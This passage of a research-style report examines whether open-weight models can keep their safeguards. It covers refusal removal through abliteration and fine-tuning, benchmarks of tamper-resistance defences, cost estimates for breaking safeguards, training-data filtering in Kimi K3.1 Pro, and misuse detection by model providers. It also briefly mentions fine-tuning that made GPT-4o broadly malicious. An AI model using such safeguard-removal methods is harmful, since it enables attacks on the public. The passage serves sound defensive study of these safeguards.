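Three of these four cases became public because somebody obtained the attacker's files. The BOSSAI server was open to outsiders, knaithe's agent exposed its own server, and Dream Security got hold of the Taiwan operator's archive. The fourth attacker hit a decoy server that a security company was recording. Operators who lock their servers and recognise decoys are much less likely to appear in the record, and they may also be better at carrying out attacks. The high rate of blunders in these cases is therefore weak evidence of how often hostile agents blunder in general. Trey Ford, quoted by Tenable, made a similar point when he called the Taiwanese government intrusion "the first one we've heard about".

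Published accounts can also exaggerate the role of autonomous agents. Security companies choose what to publish, and an attack by agents attracts more attention than a stolen password. All the companies behind these accounts sell protection. Unit 42 lists Palo Alto Networks products that defend against the threats it describes, and Tenable lists its own. Their facts may be sound, but their framing tends to emphasise the agents' autonomy. Knaithe's case was presented as an "autonomous hacking campaign", although every confirmed break-in was manual, and Sysdig calls an operation "end-to-end" without knowing where the crucial password came from.

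Police files are a useful check because police start from victims and suspects. The two available so far, from Taiwan and South Korea, describe people who used agents to commit more of a crime that was already profitable. In Taiwan, seven months before the BOSSAI attacks are supposed to have begun, PTS reported in September 2025 that hackers were selling data from Kaohsiung's emergency call system to undertakers.

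## Can released weights be made hard to retrain for harm?

When the better models refused to help the BOSSAI operator, he switched to abliterated ones, which had been edited to remove their refusals. If developers could publish weights whose refusals survived such editing, a self-hosted agent would have a safeguard that its operator could not remove. Researchers call this a tamper-resistant safeguard and have proposed dozens of designs in the past few years. Outsiders have broken nearly all the designs they have tested, and the few that partly held made the model much worse at ordinary work.

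### Why refusals come off easily

Refusal training is short compared with the first stage of training, when a model learns from trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Refusal training changes how the model responds to certain requests, but the knowledge needed to comply stays in the weights.

At each step of fine-tuning, software measures how far the model's output is from a small batch of examples (the loss) and shifts the weights slightly to lower it. To remove a safeguard, a hostile operator has to reverse only a short piece of training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes refusals breaking down after a handful of steps. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a well-meaning business may remove part of a safeguard without noticing.

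Any protection has to be in the weights themselves, because a hostile operator will leave out a separate filtering program published with them. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) describes the contest between developer and operator as lopsided, since the developer acts once, before release, and the operator controls all training after that, including the number of steps.

### Training against a simulated adversary

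The developer's problem has two levels, because the best choice of weights depends on what an adversary will do to them. Let θ stand for the published weights and a(θ) for the weights after an alteration a. Let A be the set of all alterations that the adversary can afford, H the harm that a model can do, and U its performance at ordinary work. The developer wants to solve:

min over θ of [ max over a in A of H(a(θ)) ], subject to U(θ) ≥ u

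In the inner part, the adversary picks the most harmful alteration they have the resources to make. The outer part represents the developer, who chooses weights that keep the harm low even then. The condition on U rules out useless solutions, such as filling the weights with random noise, which would resist any tampering.

Nobody can solve this exactly, because A covers every affordable way of changing billions of numbers. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, replaces the worst case with an average over a sample of simulated attacks. It looks for the weights that minimise

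λ₁ × [ average of T(a(θ)) over the simulated attacks ] + λ₂ × R(θ)

where T is high if the altered model still does well at the harmful task, R is high if the published model has lost ordinary ability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two.

Training starts from a model with a provisional safeguard that scrambles its internal activity on the dangerous subject. In each round, the software fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, as a hostile operator might, and then tests the copy on that subject. Ideally, the copy would give every possible next word equal probability, which would mean it had recovered nothing useful. The software calculates how the weights should change to bring the copy closer to this result, does the same for any other attacks it has sampled, and averages the corrections. Tracing each correction back through all 64 steps may not be feasible, so the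 software applies the average directly to the original model.

The same round also protects ordinary performance. The software runs the original model on some harmless text and calculates a correction that would keep its predictions accurate and its internal activity close to what it was before. It then combines the two corrections, adjusts the original model's weights slightly and discards the copies. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 of these rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters.

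They tested the result with multiple-choice questions that measure expert knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and 35.2% on average after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, while models with four other defences recovered to between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

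The first of these results was the best reported at the time, and it made the problem look solvable. But the formula requires protection against the worst attack an attacker has the resources to run, and TAR trains against an average of short attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that resistance varied when an attack differed from those in training.

### Noise and booby traps

Representation noising, which Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions looks like random noise at every layer. The training doesn't simulate an adversary. If this training removed the harmful information, later fine-tuning would have none to build on. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

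Other researchers have tried to make harmful retraining ruin a model's general abilities, even if it succeeds in stopping the model from refusing requests. This defense should work particularly well against agents, because a hostile operator needs a model that can plan and write working code, and a compliant model that can do neither is no threat.

Zloczower and colleagues describe three ways to set such a trap. In SEAM, the developer trains the model so that any later training towards harmful answers also makes its ordinary answers worse. In CTRAP, the developer simulates one harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to answer everyday conversation with a fixed error message. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else. An operator who wants real answers must first train the model out of this behaviour, which should damage its general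 ability to follow instructions.

These methods all address retraining, but an operator can also try to get harmful answers from a model through prompts alone. Tamirisa and colleagues excluded such attacks from their study and tested TAR only against fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested both SEAM and TAR and found them susceptible to simple attacks.

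### An early warning

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the published TAR and representation-noising models, mostly using the kinds of attack that their developers claimed they could withstand. Repeating the original tests gave results that varied widely from run to run, with a range that included the published figures but also near-complete failures. In the worst runs, the TAR model answered more than 60% of the biosecurity questions correctly, close to the undefended model's score. In some settings, the representation-noising model became about as harmful as an undefended one.

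The models also regained abilities that the two methods should have removed, even though nobody had taught them those abilities again. Much of the information must therefore have stayed in the models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) goes further and argues, as its title indicates, that even removing the information does not guarantee that a model will resist tampering. There were also side effects: a later version of the TAR model was reluctant to discuss harmless biology and performed worse on ordinary tasks, including some that the original tests had not covered.

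Qi and colleagues mainly warned policymakers that even measuring the durability of safeguards is hard, and that errors tend to make a defence look stronger than it is. Some policymakers had begun to treat durable safeguards as a way to manage the risks of open weights. The researchers didn't conclude that such safeguards are impossible, but they recommend claims as narrow as a safe's burglary rating. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

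### What TamperBench found

Part of the problem was that each team tested its defence in its own way. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had already added defences, including the TAR model.

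They modified each model in nine ways. Two imitated harmless customisation, six were malicious retraining, and one interfered with the model's internal activity as it ran. For each pairing of model and modification, they searched through 40 trials and kept the most harmful result, which is much closer to the worst case in the developer's formula than an average would be.

They measured harm with StrongREJECT, in which an automated judge scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. They measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, and counted a modification only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score. Without this limit, the harm scores can be misleading, because a modified model may have lost much of its general ability. One Qwen model,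 modified to give answers that were as harmful as possible, fell from 59% to 18% on the ability test.

All 21 models had worst-case harm scores above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered its model's worst-case score by 0.12, the largest improvement among the five defended versions. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended original, so few people would choose it when they can download the original for free. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

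Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. With four of the defences, the average harm score under malicious modification stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' ability scores to between 7% and 9%, about what guessing would give, but the models still scored 0.70 or more for harm. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

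The defences did better against a weakened attack. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences' settings, one called Booster cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no tuned defence got the score below 0.82. Larger models don't seem to be more resistant either. In preliminary tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached a harm score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

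These scores measure what a model will write in answer to a question, not whether an altered model could run a long break-in as an agent. A loss of ability within the one-tenth limit might matter more over hundreds of steps than in a single answer. That could make the defences slightly more useful against agents than these scores indicate, but nobody has tested this.

### Why more training wears a defence down

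Zloczower and colleagues suggest an explanation for these failures. They surveyed 15 defences and found that each accounts for only some of what an adversary could do. In some, the developer trains the model to stay safe when its weights or internal activity shift by up to a fixed amount. In others, the developer simulates a short attack, scrambles the internal activity that harmful questions produce at the time of training, or ties harmful ability to ordinary ability. Each method protects only a region around the published weights, and an operator can keep training until the model leaves it.

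To test this, they applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, attacked each at three training settings, and kept training, measuring harm and ability at 21 points. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The rise on the StrongREJECT scale averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1, at one setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

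The booby traps worked only partly. In one run with CTRAP on the Zephyr model, the harm score rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss that would hardly deter a hostile operator. The best result came from VAA, which trains the model to keep refusing under small changes to its weights. On Zephyr, its harm score never rose above 0.069. But the VAA model started with much less ability than the undefended Zephyr (0.425 against 0.664), and VAA did not keep harm low on the other models.

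The experiment provides stronger evidence that the defences erode than for why they do. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, with one set of harmful examples, and tested neither TAR nor representation noising. The experiment also doesn't show whether VAA would have survived a longer attack on Zephyr. Still, an attacker needs little ingenuity to defeat a defence that fails under continued training.

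Casper and colleagues note that inventors of these defences often report resistance to training on thousands of examples or more, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Researchers are now changing both the tests and the defences. *TamperTest* tracks a model throughout the attack instead of comparing it before and after. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) explores larger simulated attacks during training, and *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a developer can stop a model from later learning a chosen skill, even from new data.

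### What resistance costs an adversary

The number of training steps a safeguard withstands means little without an estimate of how much money those steps cost. The highest figure so far comes from data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the training data. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) resisted 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, or 300 million tokens. Those models had about 7 billion parameters. Suppose a developer achieved the same resistance in a model ten times as large.

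Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 300 million, or 1.26 × 10²⁰ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies rent out for AI work, might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The job would take one chip 315,000 seconds, or roughly 88 hours. An operator who rented 16 chips would finish in under six hours.

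On 28 November 2026, the implied rent for an H100 was $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, the whole job would cost about $260. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53, which would put the cost between $240 and $310.

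This is probably too low, because real jobs waste computing power. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same arithmetic gives $26, which agrees with Casper and colleagues' statement that such an attack may cost tens of dollars. The forum post, however, estimates about $200. If the post is right and jobs on larger models waste the same proportion of computing power, the 70-billion-parameter job would cost $2,000. The operator also needs suitable training data and some skill. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be, and the forum post predicts that AI agents will increasingly supply the skill.

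A safeguard would deter someone if breaking it cost more than they could spend. The table starts from a cost of $260. It assumes a lone operator has $10,000, the forum post's figure, and uses round-number guesses for the other two adversaries' budgets. The last two columns show what it would take to keep each adversary out for three years. They use the post's two estimates of how fast costs fall, 1.4-fold a year from better hardware alone and 4.2-fold if training methods also keep improving.

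| Adversary | Assumed budget | Rise in cost needed today | To last three years, slower fall in costs | To last three years, faster fall in costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone operator | $10,000 | About 40 times | About 110 times | About 2,900 times |
| Criminal group | $1 million | About 3,900 times | About 11,000 times | Out of reach |
| State | $100 million | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |

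The post points out a ceiling on what "out of reach" can mean, because nobody will pay more to break a safeguard than to train an equivalent model from scratch. If the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many as the operator needs, the ceiling is 50,000 times $260, or about $13 million. A state can afford that, so no safeguard in the weights could make a model of this size too expensive for it to use. The true ceiling is probably lower, because an operator needs only the part of the training that matters for the crime.

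The faster rate may exaggerate the problem because it includes improvements in training a model from scratch, which may help less with altering an existing one. Rental prices also don't fall steadily, and by mid-October completed H100 rentals cost 4.6% more than 30 days earlier. But even at today's prices, the cost of breaking a safeguard as good as the best on record would have to rise about 40-fold to exceed a lone operator's $10,000 budget. If the true cost is $2,000, it would have to rise fivefold.

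The calculation could change for larger models if resistance grew quickly with size. The forum post writes the cost of breaking a safeguard as C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ, where N is the number of parameters and C₀ is the known cost at size N₀. The example above uses k = 1 because the number of tokens stays the same. Starting from the post's $200 at 7 billion parameters, k would have to be slightly more than 2 to prevent an operator with $10,000 from breaking the safeguard on a 70-billion-parameter model for three years, even at the slower rate. The post found no published measurements of k, but it suggests that k is likely to be low because larger models learn from fewer examples.

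### One success is enough

These figures apply to a hostile operator who breaks the safeguard alone, but one person can break it and publish the altered weights for everyone else to download. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests and tried malicious fine-tuning on it before release, but hundreds of abliterated versions have appeared since, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. If a group spends $10,000 to break a safeguard and a thousand people download the result, the cost is $10 per person.

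A safeguard's average resistance therefore matters much less than how hard it is to break once. Suppose 300 people independently try to break one, each with a 1% chance of success. The probability that they all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts would still have about a 95% chance of being broken by at least one person. Many of these people may mean no harm and just dislike refusals, but a hostile operator can still use their work.

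Defeating most attacks is a real research achievement, but average scores are a poor guide to security because an adversary needs only one attack that works. Qi and colleagues point out that TAR's inventors reported a mean over 28 attacks, and that in the biosecurity test 20 of these were variations on one approach.

Operators can't always rely on copying a model that someone else has altered. A state that breaks a safeguard may keep the result to itself, and so may a criminal group that doesn't want competitors. Somebody has to break the safeguards on each new model, and the altered model may be worse than the original. An operator who wants a skill that nobody else has trained into a model, such as knowledge of one company's industrial equipment, will still have to pay for that training.

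### The case for delay

Defenders reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if someone will eventually break it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, and say practical methods can at best make harmful retraining sufficiently burdensome. The forum post draws a similar conclusion from the cost figures and treats safeguards as a way to gain time for other protections.

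That time is useful only if someone acts during it. A safe that resists for fifteen minutes helps because an alarm may bring the police. Nobody is watching a hostile operator who retrains a model on private machines, so defenders elsewhere have to use the delay, for example to patch software that the new model could attack. Closed models already give them a head start of perhaps six months. A safeguard that took three months to break would extend this to nine, and the nine months would start again with each new model. Nothing in the experiments suggests that current safeguards would last close to three months, since the retraining in the example takes hours.

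Making retraining harder also filters out people who are careless, impatient or short of money, and the BOSSAI operator was short of computing power. The weakened attack in TamperBench, which Booster handled well, is more like a half-hearted attempt or an accident than a determined attack. One defended Llama model in the same study also stayed safer than the original after harmless customisation, with an average harm score of 0.26 against the original's 0.35. Qi and colleagues consider this kind of protection real progress, and it would help the many businesses that adapt open models without wanting to make them dangerous.

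Making one model hard to retrain works against a hostile operator, though, only if the alternatives are hard to retrain too, as with refusals. The forum post expresses doubt that every developer would adopt even a very good safeguard. Developers currently have a strong reason not to, because the safeguards that best resist retraining also reduce the model's abilities the most.

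## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model work better?

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, so a hostile operator can retrain the model to remove the refusals and then use that knowledge. If the developer has filtered the dangerous material out of the training data, removing the refusals produces a model that complies but lacks the knowledge to help. The operator then has to train it on the subject, which takes suitable text as well as computing power.

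Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data has withstood retraining far better than the safeguards developers add after training. But the strongest results are in biology. The hostile agents documented so far were breaking into computers, and filtering has achieved much less in that area.

### How the filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch that differed only in their training data. They wanted to remove biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but closely related to making such weapons.

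Training data runs to hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter starts with a keyword search, which takes little computation. The researchers had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on the dangerous subject. Software then searched every training document for those terms and let through any that contained fewer than two, about 92% of the total. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology and from everything else. The classifier scored each document, and the software discarded those above a threshold. This second step was meant to keep harmless text that contains the key terms, since a word like "pathogen" also appears in articles about food hygiene. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, less than 1% of the computation used for training.

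Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, first on general web text and then on a smaller, more specialised collection. The baseline model trained on all of the text. The "strong" filter removed every document that the word list had caught, about 8% of the general text and 9% of the specialised text. The "weak" filter treated the general text the same way but used the classifier on the specialised text, where it removed only about 5%.

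Multiple-choice scores can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that never shows the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the baseline, but a rival method called circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking scrambles a trained model's internal activity on the dangerous subject.

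Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. That is a much better result than TAR's, but the models were small and weak even by 2025 standards, and the researchers did not train them to hold a conversation or act as agents. A loss of ability that appears only in long, difficult work would not have shown up.

### Putting the knowledge back

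The researchers then did what a hostile operator might do and retrained their models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly eroded the protection from circuit breaking.

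The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, in papers that a language model had rewritten, as well as leaving out the dangerous knowledge. This failed and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that even false biology taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such retraining run costs about $50, between the $26 from simple arithmetic and the forum post's $200. The text to retrain on may cost far more. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* therefore suggests that data may become a bigger obstacle than computing power, though nobody knows how good the data has to be.

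Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the training software ignored these tokens when adjusting the weights, and in another it also replaced them with a blank. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the filtered one did, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The gap widened as the models grew, and the filtered models remained about as good as unfiltered ones at other subjects.

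In the same study, Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. This is evidence against the old worry that a model has to know about a danger in order to refuse to help with it. A developer can therefore filter a model's training data and also train it to refuse.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. Between ordinary training steps on filtered data, they ran steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If that multiple held for the 70-billion-parameter model priced earlier, the $260 job would cost about $5,200. A lone operator with $10,000 could still afford it, but this is the first method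 to bring the cost near that budget.

Maiwald and colleagues tested the approach on specialised protein models, which developers usually release openly. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. This reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. Retraining the filtered models on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most about $80 of computing time.

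Maiwald and colleagues also found that, for one group of viral proteins, resistance grew faster than model size. Restoring the missing knowledge to the 3-billion-parameter model took between 32 and 83 times as much computation as restoring it to a model a twentieth of its size. That puts k between about 1.2 and 1.5 in the formula C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ, but k would have to be slightly above 2 to keep a lone operator from restoring such knowledge to a 70-billion-parameter model for three years. Protein models may be a poor guide to language models, and Maiwald and colleagues note that their scaling result conflicts with one of Rathi and Radford's.

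### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that people want to use. It announced the model in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the training that follows the first broad stage. Much of the added training was reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields.

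As post-training grew, Moonshot's model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it that. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the mid-training data, which is used between the broad and final stages of training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

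Moonshot measured the effect of removing security material from K3.1 Pro's training with an internal test built on real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. According to Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, the model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, then has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing and retrieve a hidden string. It has three attempts and no strict time limit. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3. A version that Moonshot trained the same way but with the security material left in solved 90.5%.

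From one public model to the next, the score therefore rose from 33.3% to 81%. Without the filtering, it would have risen to 90.5%, so the filtering removed 9.5 points from a 57-point rise, or about a sixth. This doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter in a long attack where every step has to succeed. But Maier is right that 81% is still high for a model that Moonshot planned to let anyone download.

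The effect was probably small partly because of timing. *Deep Ignorance* filtered its subject out of the training data from the start, whereas Moonshot cut material from later training, when the model could already solve a third of the tasks. Kimi K3 still had whatever it had learned about security in its broad training.

Writing an exploit means reading unfamiliar code, working out why it misbehaves and trying changes until something works. Debugging also takes much the same skills, so Moonshot could not remove them and still sell a first-rate coding model. Anatomy textbooks are fairly easy to filter out of training data, but no distinct set of documents teaches a model to be persistent with broken software.

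The test may understate the effect. A model that gets the source code and a hint doesn't need to remember much about the flaw, so the test measures skill more than knowledge. A test in which the model had to find the flaw unaided might show a larger gap between the two versions, and would be closer to what a hostile operator's agent has to do.

Kimi K3's history is a further hint that missing hacking data doesn't hold a model back for long. NIST, the US standards agency, scored K3 at 32% on a separate test of exploit writing. On 41 tasks involving the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, according to TechInformed, while the most capable models in the comparison did so on about 20. The Decoder offers one explanation, based on a US official's allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced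 hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. If that is right, K3's training data had been accidentally filtered, and a few months of mostly general training made up for it. The allegation is disputed, and the explanation is only a hypothesis.

An operator can also choose another model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot's own figures. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid setting a new record for open models, and it met that aim.

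### Measuring the worst case before release

The 81% figure is for the model as Moonshot released it. A hostile operator with the weights can retrain it on the material Moonshot removed, and Antipov points out that nobody yet knows how hard that would be. A filtered model's score after such retraining matters more than its score at release.

OpenAI had measured something similar the year before. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which is probably better than most criminals could get.

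The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. They held back the professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test.

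The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse. It scored below o3 overall in both fields, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. In outside biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It could not match human experts at finding errors in protocols. The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little to what open models could already do, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

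This is the right kind of test for a hostile operator, because it treats retraining as certain. Its main weakness is that Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, which they acknowledge understates what those models could do at worst. That makes the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was, so the error is on the cautious side. Judging each release by how much risk it adds is less cautious, because every model that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Many small additions could greatly increase the risk from open models without any single release failing the test.

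The study also suggests that halving the data had little effect. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biological datasets. It had not halved the biology data for its model o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology when neither refused to answer. Rathi and Radford give an example that helps explain why. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from stray phrases in English web pages. If a model can learn from so little text, a filter has to remove nearly everything on a subject.

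Later developers have taken up parts of this. Moonshot published its comparison with and without the security material, which OpenAI didn't do for a matched pair of models, but Moonshot has offered no evidence that the reduction survives retraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection of individual harms to future work. Maier suggests that all developers could report a comparison like Moonshot's. If they also retrained the filtered model and reported that score, it would be clearer what a hostile operator could probably achieve.

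### When the agent can look it up

*Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt, a weakness that matters more for agents than for chatbots. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, whether used alone or added to a filtered model, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

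Most agents can search the web, and the agents in the Taiwanese government intrusion found and downloaded documentation that nobody had pointed them to. *Deep Ignorance* argues that an agent adds little by finding a dangerous fact through search, since its operator could find it the same way. That holds for an operator who wants only information, but it is less reassuring when the operator wants the work done, because the agent can read the manual and carry out the instructions without the operator having to understand them.

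Still, the test was easier than a real task, because each abstract contained the answer and a non-expert could have found it. An agent with a real task has to work out what to search for, recognise a good source and combine details from several places, which is hard in a subject it wasn't trained on. Some expertise isn't written down clearly anywhere. The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than the experts, even with a browser and specific training in correcting protocols. Filtering probably slows down an agent with a real task, but nobody has published a test of how much.

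*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and benign science share too many words and ideas for a filter to separate them. It proposes keeping the hazardous text in the training data and placing a marker before each dangerous sentence, so that the model learns to treat those sentences differently. Models trained this way kept 93% of their score on a test of general knowledge. The method may suit a company that keeps its weights private, but with open weights, a hostile operator could try to extract the knowledge from the model and, if that worked, would not need to look it up.

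### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model doesn't make it more likely to refuse harmful requests. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits, so its low scores reflected a lack of ability. When K3.1 Pro gained that ability, filtering did nothing to make it refuse.

Developers have also tried to filter out bad behaviour, with poor results. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, then gave the models refusal training, and sometimes found them easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance* tested one such family of models and found that it didn't consistently resist retraining any better. It suggests that this is because a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, while a model can learn rudeness or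 a readiness to obey without any particular document. This is a guess, but it fits the fine-tuning experiments in which bad advice about car maintenance was enough to make GPT-4o broadly malicious.

Many crimes need no rare knowledge. To impersonate a bank, an agent needs only to write well, be patient and know roughly how banks write to people. Harassing somebody takes even less. To remove these abilities, a developer would have to remove the ability to write a convincing letter. The hacking cases were similar. The agents used familiar techniques, and the breaches in Taiwan's government systems came from weak passwords and bad settings. Even with a perfect filter for advanced exploits, most of that damage would still have been possible.

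The case for filtering is strongest for biological and chemical weapons. The dangerous material is specialised, relatively little of it is useful outside a few professions, and some of it is hard to find or to turn into training data. Mistakes are also harder to correct in a laboratory than on a computer. JADEPUFFER's agent corrected a failed login in seconds, and a model that can do this has little need to be taught the answer beforehand. A laboratory mistake might waste weeks and a supply of materials, and the agent may never learn what went wrong.

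## What can companies that serve models detect and stop?

An inference provider can act while an agent is working, because an agent on a hosted model has to send the provider a request before every step. A developer, by contrast, can filter training data or build in safeguards only before it publishes a model.

Each request to the model contains the operator's instructions and whatever the agent's tools returned from the last step, and the provider's machines produce the reply. The provider may therefore see the stolen data as well as the order to steal it. It also knows which account sent the request, how that account pays, roughly where the connection comes from and how fast the requests arrive. It can't see what the operator does by hand or asks another company's model to do.

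### From a request to a ban

Anthropic, which develops and serves the Claude models, says it uses automated classifiers to look for signs of misuse. On the most capable models, the classifiers also block prohibited requests, such as requests to develop ransomware (Guru, Moix and Klein, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026). Anthropic handles riskier requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender through a verification programme for security professionals.

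Human investigators look for the larger pattern and connections between accounts. They ban the accounts involved, warn victims and authorities, and share indicators, such as internet addresses and malware names, that help other companies recognise the same attacker. Some investigations start with a tip from outside the company. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led it to a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

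A classifier can block a request immediately, but one request may reveal very little of what the operator is doing. Piecing together a whole campaign can take an investigator days, and the agent may be working in the meantime.

### Campaigns that Anthropic stopped

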